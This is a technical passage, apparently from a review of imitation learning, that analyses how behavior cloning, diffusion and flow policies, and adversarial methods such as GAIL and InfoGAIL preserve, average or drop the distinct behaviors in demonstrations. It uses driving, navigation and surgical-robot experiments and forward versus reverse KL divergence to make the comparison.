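Datres and colleagues derive a limit on β beyond which the policy must lose modes. To identify one of K equally common modes without error, the code needs at least log K nats of information about the action, which is 0.69 nats for two modes and 2.77 for sixteen. If the decoder may produce the wrong mode with probability ρ, the requirement falls to

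b = log K − H(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1)

where H(ρ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ρ. The KL penalty before multiplication by β is at least as large as the information in the code. A policy that ignores the code can have a penalty of zero, so its total loss is just its reconstruction error, C. The best policy's loss can't exceed C, so β times the required information can't either:

β ≤ C / b

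They tested this on simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy receives one image and plans a 60-step path around obstacles. The task Circle has two routes and Sequential has four. For an error rate of 10 percent, the limit is 0.459/0.368 = 1.25 for Circle and 0.347/0.951 = 0.365 for Sequential.

Keeping β below these limits is necessary but far from sufficient to preserve the modes, which vanished at much lower values. On Circle, the success rate fell from 97 percent at β = 0.01 to 90 percent at 0.1, 17 percent at 0.31 and zero at 0.62. On Sequential, it fell from 94 percent at 0.01 to 73 percent at 0.02 and zero at 0.04, which is about a ninth of the limit.

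ACT, a widely used robot policy of this type, sets β to 10 by default, which Datres and colleagues consider likely to produce policies with a single mode. This default is 8 times the limit on one of their two tasks and 27 times the limit on the other. But the limit depends on the size of the reconstruction error, so it has to be recomputed for each system and dataset.

The collapse at high β can be interpreted as the result of assuming that people's actions are very noisy. These CVAEs minimize absolute error, and dividing their loss by β gives the standard loss for a decoder that adds Laplace noise with a spread proportional to β. Once the assumed noise is as wide as the gap between left and right, encoding the difference reduces the error term by less than it adds to the penalty. Forward KL then averages the two behaviors because the assumed policy class is too noisy to keep them apart.

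Other regularizers compare only the overall distribution of codes with the prior, so each code can still identify its mode. But the random codes used at deployment may then fall outside the regions that the decoder can use. Across the four navigation tasks, one such policy produced valid paths from 72 percent of the encoder's codes but only 57 percent of random ones. The ordinary CVAE produced valid paths from 65 percent of the encoder's codes and 61 percent of random ones.

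### How diffusion and flow policies separate modes

Diffusion and flow policies start from random noise and turn it into an action in steps. To train a flow policy, one draws a noise sample z and a demonstrated action a, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

x = (1 − t) z + t a

The network learns to predict the direction a − z from this point by minimizing squared error. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) explain in *MARS Policy* that squared error also leads to averaging here, because many lines pass through the same point. But the network averages directions, and different starting noise can still lead to different actions.

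For example, suppose left is −1 and right is +1, both are equally common, and the noise comes from a standard normal distribution. At t = 0, the starting point is independent of the side, so the average destination is zero. At t = 0.5, a point at 0.5 has an 88 percent probability of heading right, so its average destination is 0.76. As t approaches 1, the average destination approaches +1 for a path that started above zero and −1 for one that started below.

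Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, prove that if such a flow reproduces the demonstrator mixture exactly, each mode has its own region of noise, whose probability equals the mode's share of the data. For the hundred drivers, 49 percent of the noise leads left, 49 percent leads right and 2 percent leads to a crash. (A designer can exploit these regions to choose a mode, as discussed later.)

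A real network maps noise to actions continuously, so some noise values between those that steer left and those that steer right must produce actions in between. Suppose the noise is one-dimensional and the steering angle changes by L degrees per unit of noise near the boundary. The band of angles that hit the obstacle is 10 degrees wide, so it takes up 10/L units of noise. With L = 10, the car steers into the obstacle 38 percent of the time, much like the single Gaussian. To reduce this to 2 percent, L has to be about 200.

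Datres and colleagues prove general versions of this argument. Let L be the map's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches distances, and let Δ be the smallest distance between two modes. The number N of modes that each receive more than probability τ satisfies

N ≤ 1 + c(τ) × L/Δ, with c(τ) = 2 (√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. A smoother map can therefore hold fewer modes. The bound is very loose when τ is small, though. At τ = 1 percent, c is about 545, so even L/Δ = 0.03 would permit sixteen modes.

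Their more informative result concerns *bridges*, the regions of noise that lead to actions outside every mode. If B is the total probability of these regions, then

B × L/Δ ≥ ½ (N − 1) φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

where φ is the standard normal density. A map that covers many modes must therefore be steep or produce many invalid actions. The table applies the formula to modes with at least 1 percent probability each and compares the required steepness with what Datres and colleagues measured in flow policies. Radial and Corridor are navigation tasks with sixteen routes each.

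| Task | Modes | L/Δ needed to keep bridges under 1% | Measured L/Δ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 4 | 17.7 | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 20 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 20 | 1.7 | 0.41 |

The researchers measured the constants on sampled pairs of noise, so the true values could be higher. But they also moved in a straight line from noise that led to one mode to noise that led to another. On the two sixteen-mode tasks, about half the points on that line produced invalid paths, compared with almost none on the other two tasks.

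Other expressive policies also failed often, with success rates of 0.37 to 0.52 averaged over the two sixteen-mode tasks. They still covered nearly all the modes, where a mode counts as covered if at least one successful run uses it. The regression policy failed in every run on all four tasks. Bridges may not explain all the failures, because a policy with discrete codes, which has no continuous path from one code to another, had a success rate of only 0.52. Still, the flow results fit the original complaint about forward KL, since the flow policies covered every mode and filled some of the space between them.

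### Grasping tissue on either side of a forbidden region

Datres and colleagues also tested the policies on a surgical robot. The robot had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel while avoiding a region in the middle that represented sensitive tissue, such as a tumor. Both sides of the region were safe to grasp, and the 90 demonstrations were split evenly between them. Each policy made 20 attempts.

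| Policy | Sides used | Successes | Attempts that entered the forbidden region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | neither | 0 (0%) | 20 |
| Autoencoder that collapsed to one mode | one | 17 (85%) | 2 |
| Flow | both | 19 (95%) | 1 |
| CVAE | both | 17 (85%) | 2 |
| Autoencoder with overall code matching | both | 13 (65%) | 3 |
| Flow over latent codes | both | 16 (80%) | 0 |

Losing a mode did little harm here because the remaining side was safe, but averaging was disastrous. The flow policy shows that a policy can cover both modes without averaging them. With 20 attempts each, the difference between 17 and 19 successes is too small to show that keeping to one side made the robot more reliable. Keeping to one side did make the robot more predictable, since the flow policy split its attempts evenly between the two. But if something had blocked the side it used, the collapsed policy would have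 had no alternative.

The collapsed policy lost a mode during ordinary autoencoder training, without reverse KL, so a policy that reproduces only one mode is not by itself evidence of a mode-seeking objective.

### Balanced demonstrations, one-sided policies

Diffusion policies can also lose modes. One explanation, mentioned in the first section, is that datasets usually pair each observation with a single mode. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* that modes can be lost even when the data is perfectly balanced. They used Push-T, a standard task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The block started rotated by 180 degrees, so turning it clockwise worked as well as counterclockwise. In every training batch, each demonstration appeared with its mirror image.

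Ten policies trained with different random seeds each turned the block mostly in one direction, on average in 97.6 percent of runs. Eight of the ten never turned it the other way in 50 runs. The more frequent direction varied with the seed.

To test whether the objective was the cause, Zhang and colleagues computed an exact denoiser directly from the demonstrations, with no neural network. It used both directions about equally often. From the same 256 noise samples, its outputs matched 174 different demonstrated action sequences, while the trained policies' outputs matched 2.6 on average. The objective's optimum therefore covers both modes, but the networks did not reach it.

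Their proposed explanation starts with the noise levels at which the two modes overlap. The best prediction there is close to the average, and it has to change sharply as the modes separate. The trained networks' response at that point was only 5.6 percent as strong as the exact denoiser's, so a small accidental asymmetry could send nearly all samples to the same mode. Pairing each action with similar noise during training raised the response to 45 percent of the exact denoiser's. On three tasks with two modes, this pairing increased the share of the less common mode by a factor of 6 to 15.

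In a simplified linear model, *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) found that flow matching, unlike a variational objective, does not get permanently stuck in a collapsed state. But a model can learn the modes one after another, so it may look collapsed partway through training. It is not known whether longer training would bring back the missing direction in Push-T.

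Training with a forward-KL objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will use both sides. "Mode-covering" describes what the best available policy would do, and training may not find that policy.

### What the usual benchmarks test

If expressive policies succeed because they keep modes apart, they should do much better than regression on tasks with several valid actions. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Much Ado About Noising* on 28 common behavior-cloning benchmarks. They used the same architectures for both kinds of policy, since the generative policy often had a better network in earlier comparisons. For regression, they set the noise input to zero.

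Flow policies were more than 5 percent better than regression policies on only a few tasks. These were tasks that required high precision, such as inserting one part into another, not the tasks best known for multiple modes. Architecture usually mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

They then replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If the policy had distinct modes, this should have caused the same failures as training with squared error.

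| Task | Success with sampled actions | Success with the mean action |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The actions sampled from the flow policies formed a single cluster even in states chosen for their ambiguity, such as a symmetric position in Push-T, so the policies evidently had little to average.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues removed variation from the data by collecting new demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero. Flow still beat regression on Tool-Hang, 0.72 to 0.64, but the gap was less than half what it had been with human demonstrations, where flow scored 0.78 and regression 0.58. Hidden variation among the human actions may therefore account for part of the original advantage. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to computing the action in several supervised steps, with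 noise added during training. Their own two-step regression policy, which uses no noise at deployment, performed about as well as flow.

The test with mean actions examines the trained policies and can't by itself show that the demonstrations had only one mode. Zhang and colleagues obtained one-sided policies on Push-T from data with two balanced modes, and those policies would also have passed it. Fortunately, Datres and colleagues examined the datasets directly. For each state they found similar states in other demonstrations, modeled the actions that followed, and counted the distinct peaks with at least 2.5 percent of the probability. On the navigation tasks, this method gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 modes, almost exactly the true numbers. For robot data, they estimated the average number of modes per state over the next 10 and 30 actions:

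| Dataset | Next 10 actions | Next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

All but the last are standard simulation benchmarks, and researchers had used several of them specifically to evaluate policies that capture multiple modes. Regression did well on many of them. On UR3 BlockPush, it completed an average of 1.99 of 2 goals, while the flow policy completed 1.61 at its best and 0.47 at the end of training.

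Some datasets are more varied than others. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) grouped similar states and checked how often the most common type of action occurred in each group. Demonstrations of picking and pushing with a robot arm were fairly uniform, while those of walking and of rotating an object in a robot hand varied more. Researchers can also collect varied data on purpose, as in *From Noise to Control* (2026), which uses demonstrations with eight ways of closing a drawer and four places to grasp the rim of a cup.

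A task can also involve important choices when its average number of modes per state is near one. Jia and colleagues observe that robots have several valid options mainly at junctions, and that the rest of a task is close to deterministic. If a run has 100 states and only three of them offer two options, the average is 1.03 modes per state. A policy that averages the two options at one of those three junctions can still make the run fail.

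### Data from people who really differ

These results suggest that much of the averaging attributed to forward KL comes from weak policy classes instead. They are weaker evidence about pools of thousands of game players or computer users. Pan and colleagues leave open how common multiple modes are in data that covers many tasks, and Datres and colleagues leave this open for large collections of real robot data.

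Pan and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks seem to have one mode because sparse data rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly the same observation, as in the first section's example. A policy can then switch between modes in response to small differences in what it observes. In the Kitchen task, where the robot can do several chores in any order, deterministic regression policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did. A deterministic policy always acts the same way in exactly the same state, but an observer who can't see the small differences between states may find it as hard to predict as a policy that chooses at random.

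As more people record the same situations, open disagreements should become more common, and the policy will need to represent more modes per state. By the bridge formula, a flow that gives each of fifty modes at least 1 percent and keeps invalid actions under 1 percent needs L/Δ of about 65, compared with 20 for sixteen modes. Unequal shares make this harder because, as Ma and colleagues note, rare modes provide little training signal, which blurs their regions of noise and can make the policy favor the common modes.

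The theory also assumes well-separated modes, while many differences between people are matters of degree. Suppose 98 drivers take a bend at 80 km/h and two take it at 150. A regression policy takes it at the mean speed, 81.4 km/h, which is safe if 80 is. A fully expressive clone chooses 150 in 2 percent of its decisions. Reverse KL would not change that, because forward and reverse KL have the same minimizer when the policy can match the demonstrators' distribution exactly. For traits like speed, averaging can make a clone less extreme than a faithful copy of the pool, even though averaging steers it into an obstacle that some demonstrators pass on the left and others on the right.

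## How adversarial imitation works and why it loses behaviors

Unlike behavior cloning, adversarial imitation gives the learner practice in acting. It adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations, usually images, while another learns to tell them from real examples. In imitation learning, the policy replaces the image generator, and the classifier, called the discriminator, receives state-action pairs instead of images.

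### One round of GAIL

Ho and Ermon arrived at GAIL by way of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrators' behavior optimal and then trains a policy to maximize it. The search is expensive because each candidate reward poses a new reinforcement learning problem. They proved that the two stages together amount to matching the demonstrators' occupancy measure, so a learner can work on the match directly. GAIL does this by repeating four steps:

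1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator a little further on these pairs and the demonstrators' pairs. Its output D is the probability that a pair came from the demonstrators.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), which is high if the pair could pass for a demonstrator's.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to increase its total reward, with a limit on how far it may change in one update.

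(Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner. The labels here follow later papers, and the method is the same.)

Since the reward adds up over the whole run, the policy also learns to return to states where it can act like a demonstrator. This counteracts the compounding errors of behavior cloning. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tested. However, GAIL needed about as many interactions with the environment as were used to train the expert on the true reward. Each task had a single expert, so these results don't show how GAIL handles varied demonstrators.

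### From a classifier to a divergence

Take a state-action pair with probability p under the demonstrators and q under the learner. If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of data from both, this pair contributes

p log D + q log(1 − D)

to the score it maximizes. The best output is D = p/(p + q), which means that

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q)

An ideal discriminator therefore reveals the density ratio, which reverse KL needs, and it learns this ratio from samples alone.

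Inserting the ideal output into the score and summing over all pairs gives 2 JS(p, q) − log 4. A policy that makes the discriminator's best score as low as possible thus minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures. The full objective also has an entropy bonus:

minimize JS(p, q) − λH(π)

Here H(π) is the average of −log π(a|s) over the learner's own run, and λ sets its weight. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several interacting agents, still describes GAIL by this formula. In the original experiments, Ho and Ermon left out the bonus (λ = 0) on every task except Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. They set λ to 0.001 for that task.

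Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the same loop with the reward log D − log(1 − D). With an ideal discriminator, this reward equals log(p/q), and its average over the learner's behavior is −KL(q || p). AIRL therefore minimizes reverse KL, as Ghasemipour and colleagues show.

### What each reward encourages

Ghasemipour and colleagues compare these methods by plotting each reward against the log density ratio. They include FAIRL, their forward-KL variant of AIRL, whose reward is −(p/q) log(p/q). They also write GAIL's reward as log D instead of −log(1 − D). The table gives all four rewards for behaviors from the driving example, in which policy A nearly always goes left and policy M hits the obstacle 40 percent of the time.

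| Behavior | p/q | AIRL | GAIL, −log(1 − D) | GAIL, log D | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M crashing | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.04 | 0.15 |
| A going left | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.41 | −1.10 | 0.35 |
| Anything done at the demonstrators' rate | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| A going right | 49 | 3.89 | 3.91 | −0.02 | −191 |

The policy update depends on how the rewards differ within a column. AIRL's reward is unbounded in both directions, so the learner gains by doing more of what it neglects and less of what it overdoes. The original GAIL reward is large for neglected behavior but levels off near zero for overdone behavior, so crashing twenty times as often as the expert earns almost the same as crashing a thousand times as often. The log D reward instead levels off for neglected behavior and keeps falling as behavior becomes more overdone. Ghasemipour and colleagues accordingly describe GAIL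 as only discouraging the policy from doing things more often than the expert.

The two GAIL rewards also lead to different divergences. A policy update treats the reward as fixed, and working out the gradient for an ideal discriminator shows that −log(1 − D) reduces 2 JS(p, q), while log D reduces 2 KL(m || p), where m is again the midpoint of p and q. That second divergence is infinite if the learner does anything that no demonstrator does, and it stays finite if the learner drops a mode. In this respect it behaves like reverse KL. In fact, AIRL's reward is the sum of the two GAIL rewards, and reverse KL is the sum of the two divergences:

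| | 2 JS, from −log(1 − D) | 2 KL(m ‖ p), from log D | Reverse KL, from AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | **0.25** | **0.63** |
| M | **0.26** | 0.65 | 0.90 |

(Values are in nats and rounded; bold marks the closer policy.)

Changing one line of code therefore reverses GAIL's preference between a car that keeps to one side and a car that often crashes.

The sign of the reward can also matter. The original reward is always positive, which favors longer runs, while the log D reward is always negative, which favors shorter ones. The sign makes no difference if all runs have the same length, which is one of the cases that Ghasemipour and colleagues' derivation covers. But if a crash ends the run, the log D reward can favor crashing even when no demonstrator crashed.

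FAIRL's reward peaks for behavior the learner does about 2.7 times as often as the demonstrators, and it is strongly negative for behavior the learner neglects. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as covering the demonstrators' distribution from the outside inward. The average reward is indeed −KL(p || q), but the reward depends on the policy, so an update that treats it as fixed does not follow the gradient of forward KL. Suppose the demonstrators split evenly between left and right, and the learner goes left 51 percent of the time. The reward is 0.019 for left and −0.021 for right, so the next update pushes the learner further left. The adversarial forward-KL method of Ke and colleagues uses the density ratio itself as the reward, which pushes the learner back toward an even split. FAIRL nevertheless performed well in experiments discussed later, so this idealized analysis must leave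 out something that matters in practice.

### Does GAIL cover modes or seek them?

Researchers disagree about whether GAIL is mode-covering or mode-seeking. Ke and colleagues group it with behavior cloning as a method that covers modes and fills the space between them. Ghasemipour and colleagues consider it more mode-seeking than behavior cloning. In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017), Wang, Merel and colleagues call it "inherently mode-seeking".

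Ke and colleagues qualify their classification in their detailed discussion, where they write that Jensen–Shannon "may fall into either behavior class", depending on the environment, the demonstrations and the starting point of training. As the first section showed, whether Jensen–Shannon favors A or M depends on how often M crashes. When the policy is a single Gaussian over steering angles, Jensen–Shannon favors one side. For the hundred drivers, a narrow curve over the left-hand side has a divergence of 0.22, against about 0.37 for the wide curve that forward KL selects. GAIL's divergence can therefore agree with forward KL in one policy class and with reverse KL in another.

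The claim by Ghasemipour and colleagues is only comparative, and the penalty rates in the first section support it. The log D reward they use makes the case stronger. They offered mode-seeking as one possible reason why GAIL and AIRL outperform cloning when demonstrations are scarce. Their experiments could not settle this, and they called for tests with experts who behave in several ways.

Wang and colleagues base their claim on the experiment by Theis and colleagues described in the first section, which fitted a single Gaussian. But the preference for one mode disappears when the policy class contains the demonstrator mixture, so mode-seeking is not inherent in the divergence. Wang and colleagues also describe policy gradients, the reinforcement learning updates in GAIL's last step, as mode-seeking. This part of their explanation is stronger because it also applies when the policy class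 contains the mixture.

The f-GAIL method of Zhang and colleagues learns the function f during training, choosing the divergence that makes the current gap between learner and expert largest. On a simulated walking task, it reached 80 to 95 percent of the expert's return, compared with 30 to 70 percent for GAIL and a reverse-KL method. But the designer does not know beforehand how heavily the learned divergence will penalize a missing mode relative to off-support behavior.

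### How the training game drops modes

GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence only if its discriminator is ideal. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) states this condition as infinite capacity, but Ho and Ermon's discriminators had two hidden layers of 100 units. A limited discriminator can fail to detect that the learner is averaging behaviors or dropping one. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle, half steer 10 degrees right, and the learner always goes straight into it. A discriminator whose logit is a linear function of the steering angle can only compare averages. Both averages are zero, so its best output is one half for every angle, and the learner gets no signal that anything is wrong. If the discriminator instead receives only the size of each turn, it cannot distinguish a learner that always steers 10 degrees left from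 the demonstrators.

In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) found such a gap in a driving simulator. Their demonstrators passed another car on either the left or the right, but the GAIL policy passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because the discriminator judges one state-action pair at a time, so the policy can do well by matching most pairs without matching any whole run. The two-obstacle road in the first section has the same problem, and there even an ideal discriminator could not detect it from single pairs.

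Alternating between discriminator and policy updates creates another difficulty. While the discriminator is fixed, the learner's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for its actions, so it does best by taking only the actions with the highest reward. Suppose the demonstrators split evenly between left and right, and the learner goes left 60 percent of the time. Going right now earns more, so a learner that fully optimizes this reward will always go right. The next discriminator will then give left a higher reward, and the learner will switch completely again. The policy can stay mixed only if the discriminator is updated after small policy changes, which is one reason the limit on each update is important.

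In principle, the entropy bonus also favors mixed policies, but at a weight of 0.001 its effect is small. In a single choice between two options, a reward difference of 0.01 makes the optimal policy choose the better option about 22,000 times as often as the other. A much larger bonus would keep both sides in use, but it would also favor randomness for its own sake, and in the extreme the car would choose evenly among going left, going right and crashing.

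A mode that the learner has nearly abandoned is also hard to recover. For example, a learner might go right once in ten thousand runs and otherwise go left. With an ideal discriminator, passing on the right earns a reward of about 8.5 under the original GAIL formula, far more than passing on the left. But the policy gradient multiplies this advantage by the probability of going right, so the push toward the right is only about 0.0008, as weak as the push from reverse KL in the first section.

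In theory, forward KL does not have this weakness, since its gradient toward the right is 0.49. In behavior cloning, that gradient comes from the demonstrations, almost half of which show a pass on the right. An adversarial method has to estimate it from the learner's own runs. If each update uses 1,000 runs, about 90 percent of updates will include no pass on the right. In the others, a single run will earn a reward of about 4,900, but the limit on policy changes will largely cancel its effect. Adversarial training can therefore drop modes even with a forward-KL objective, because correcting a missing mode depends on samples that the learner rarely produces.

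Experiments confirm that GAIL loses modes, but not always through mode-seeking. In *Distributional Cloning for Stabilized Imitation Learning via ADMM* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained policies with several methods on 18 demonstrations of a robot arm that reached for four targets equally often. GAIL's policy mostly went to one target. In another task, the demonstrations showed HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, running both forward and backward, and GAIL's policy reproduced neither behavior recognizably. Wang and colleagues saw both problems in one experiment, where GAIL policies for a simulated walker were much less diverse than the demonstrations and also blended different gaits.

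Zhang and colleagues also measured KL in both directions between the expert's and the learner's state distributions. If GAIL is more mode-seeking than cloning, it should have a higher forward KL and a lower reverse KL.

| Task | Forward KL, cloning | Forward KL, GAIL | Reverse KL, cloning | Reverse KL, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, two targets | 2.60 | 2.47 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Arm, four targets | 4.23 | 4.49 | 6.33 | 6.22 |
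| HalfCheetah, two directions | 6.74 | 4.52 | 12.78 | 18.13 |

Only the four-target task fits the prediction, and the differences there are small. On HalfCheetah, the pattern is strongly reversed, partly because the cloned policy ran only forward, which is another case of a method with a forward-KL objective losing a mode.

In the same experiments, three methods that use reinforcement learning without a trained discriminator each missed one of the arm's four targets, so the adversarial game can't be the only cause of mode dropping. Like GAIL, these methods train a policy to maximize a reward for its own behavior, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewards they use encourage mode-seeking. Zhang and colleagues' own method reached all four targets. After each round, it averages the parameters of two copies of the policy, one trained by cloning and the other by reinforcement learning with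 a reward for visiting likely states.

### Giving each mode a code

Several methods give the policy a latent code, like those in the previous section, that stays fixed throughout a run, because without one little pushes the policy to keep modes apart. With the code, the policy doesn't have to choose a mode at every step and can follow the same one for the whole run.

A policy might simply ignore the code. InfoGAIL discourages this by rewarding mutual information between the code and the behavior. A further network, Q, tries to infer the code c from what the policy does, and the policy receives a bonus proportional to

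E[log Q(c | behavior)] + H(c)

For two equally likely codes, the bonus before weighting reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.69 nats, when Q always infers the code correctly. If the policy ignores the code, the bonus is at most zero. In practice, Q receives only one state-action pair at a time, because inference from whole runs of camera images would take too much computation.

Li and colleagues tested this on 80 demonstrations of passing another car. During training, the two codes came to represent passing on the left and passing on the right. No one had labeled the demonstrations, but Q assigned 81.9 percent of the demonstrators' state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 55.4 percent for ordinary clustering. Li and colleagues also report that the full method drove slightly farther without a collision than the human demonstrator. That experiment used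 no latent code and added a reward for speed, so it is not evidence about preserving modes.

The bonus rewards any difference that Q can detect, whether or not the demonstrators differ in that way. A policy that always passes on the left, slightly faster with one code than with the other, could receive much of the bonus. InfoGAIL also requires the designer to fix the frequency of each code before training. Suppose 90 percent of drivers pass on the left but the two codes are equally likely. If each code produces passes on only one side, the learner passes on the right five times as often as the demonstrators. To match them, one code has to produce only left passes and the other has to produce left passes 80 percent of the time, so the codes no longer cleanly separate the two behaviors.

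Wang and colleagues avoid choosing these frequencies by computing codes from the demonstrations. They first use behavior cloning to train a variational autoencoder whose encoder turns each demonstration into a code. Adversarial training then repeatedly draws a demonstration, gives its code to both the policy and the discriminator, and rewards the policy for resembling demonstrations with that code. With ideal components, the objective averages, over codes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between demonstrators and learner *given the code*. If the code shows which side the driver took, each code has only one mode, so the policy has no other mode to drop. Each behavior also keeps its share of the data, because training draws codes from the demonstrations.

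Wang and colleagues tested this design on 1,200 demonstrations from 60 simulated walkers, which moved forward and backward at various speeds, each with its own gait. The cloned autoencoder could imitate some of these but did poorly overall. Adversarial training made it much more reliable and brought its speeds closer to those of the demonstrations. It also made a simulated humanoid, trained on 250 demonstrations in styles such as "cat", "chicken" and "drunk", fall far less often. The design gets its variety from cloning and its robustness from the adversarial stage. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) similarly combines GAIL with a form of cloning that separates modes. It reports better separation than InfoGAIL or Wang and colleagues' method, especially for discrete modes.

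A code computed from each demonstration preserves bad behavior as faithfully as good behavior. With the hundred drivers, two of the codes would reproduce crashes. Blending codes can also cause problems. When Li and colleagues gave their policy an equal mix of two codes on a bend, the car took a path between the inside and outside lanes. They considered this a promising sign of generalization. It is harmless on a bend, but if the two codes represent passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, a path halfway between them leads into the obstacle.

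### Rare modes and a few labels

A mixed pool of demonstrations usually contains some behaviors more often than others. *Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) makes two main changes to InfoGAIL to handle this. Training adjusts the frequencies of the codes to match the data, and a person labels between 0.5 and 2 percent of the demonstrations by mode. An additional term in the training objective encourages confident classification of the unlabeled demonstrations, in overall proportions that match the learned frequencies.

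Normalized mutual information measures how closely the codes correspond to the true modes, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The comparison below covers an arm with six targets and a humanoid that runs forward, runs backward or balances. For the arm, the most common mode had up to 100 times as much data as the rarest.

| Method | Labels | Learned code frequencies | Arm | Humanoid |
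|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | none | no | 0.153 | 0.388 |
| InfoGAIL | none | no | 0.301 | 0.550 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | none | yes | 0.311 | 0.503 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL with fixed frequencies | few | no | 0.607 | 0.638 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | few | yes | 0.662 | 0.696 |

Most of the improvement comes from the labels. Learning the frequencies without labels made almost no difference on the arm and gave a lower score on the humanoid. A few labels doubled InfoGAIL's score on the arm, even with fixed frequencies. A method that used labels for all the data scored only 0.537 and 0.544. Fu and colleagues suggest that the imbalance hampered its classifier, while their own small labeled set contained equal amounts of each mode.

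The method held up fairly well as the task became harder. Raising the imbalance on the arm from 20 to 200 left the rarest modes with only about two demonstrations each and lowered the method's score from 0.704 to 0.625, while InfoGAIL's fell from 0.328 to 0.291. Increasing the number of modes from 2 to 12 lowered the method's score from 0.711 to 0.613. But these scores measure whether codes and modes correspond, not whether the learner uses each mode as often as the demonstrators do.

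Labeled codes also make the policy easier to control. If one code means "left", another "right" and a third "crash", an operator can set the policy to the first and never use the third. The car then behaves more predictably, and within a narrower range, than the demonstrators it learned from. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that for this to work, someone must know the number of modes and label examples of each. That is easy for a few ways of reaching or running, but nobody has a list of the modes among thousands of computer users who differ in skill and aims.

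Recent research also studies codes in policies trained without a discriminator, such as the cloned policies in Datres et al. (2026) and Ma et al. (2026). Cloning computes its loss on the demonstrations, so a rare mode still contributes to the gradient after the learner has stopped producing it.

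## Other ways to minimize reverse KL

Reverse KL requires the demonstrators' probability for whatever the learner does, which recordings don't supply. Adversarial methods estimate the density ratio with a classifier. Other methods query a live demonstrator, replace the divergence with a bound, or look only for the demonstrators' most common action. Language models trained to copy another model avoid the problem because the model they copy outputs its probabilities.

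### What a finite dataset can't show

Suppose a learner drives onto the verge in 10 percent of its runs, and drivers never did so in a hundred recorded runs. If drivers in general do so once in 200 runs, this behavior adds 0.1 × log(0.1/0.005) ≈ 0.30 nats to the reverse KL. If they do so once in 10,000 runs, it adds 0.69 nats, and if they never do, the divergence is infinite. The recordings are compatible with all three cases. Even if the rate were one in 200, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing no driving on the verge in a hundred runs. Recordings can give a lower bound on the divergence by showing that drivers rarely drive onto the verge, but no finite number of recordings can give an upper bound.

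Ke and colleagues argue more generally that, without assumptions about the demonstrators, a finite sample can't establish which behaviors have zero probability, so the only upper bound on reverse KL that always holds is infinity. Their adversarial method minimizes an estimate of a lower bound, so a policy can score well either because it resembles the demonstrators or because the estimator has missed a difference.

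The estimator is also hard to learn, because its ideal output for reverse KL depends on the learner's probability divided by the demonstrators'. Policy M from the first section crashes in 40 percent of runs, so this ratio for crashes is 20 if the demonstrators crash in 2 percent of runs and 4,000 if they crash once in 10,000. Ke and colleagues warn that learning such an unbounded function may take exponentially many samples. AIRL's classifier learns the logarithm of the ratio, which grows much more slowly (3.0 and 8.3 in these two cases) but is also unbounded.

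They suggest two remedies. One is to add the same random noise to the demonstrators' and the learner's behavior so that the two always overlap. If every demonstrator steers exactly 10 degrees left and the learner steers 8, the reverse KL is infinite, but adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree to both reduces it to 2 nats. The other is to use what the designer already knows. If the demonstrators clearly avoid obstacles, the designer can train a clone and add a penalty for hitting obstacles. This needs no density ratio, but it covers only the hazards the designer lists.

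### Tests on three actions and nine squares

In the three-action test behind the first section's driving example, the blending policy chose each of the expert's two actions 28 percent of the time and the third action, which the expert never chose, 44 percent of the time. Its forward KL is 0.58, while the one-sided policies have a reverse KL of 0.69. Jensen–Shannon divergence is slightly lower for the blending policy (0.18) than for the one-sided policies (0.22), but it would be lower for the one-sided policies if the blending policy chose the third action more than half the time.

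In the grid of nine squares, where noise affected both the controls and the movement, reverse KL again selected a single route.

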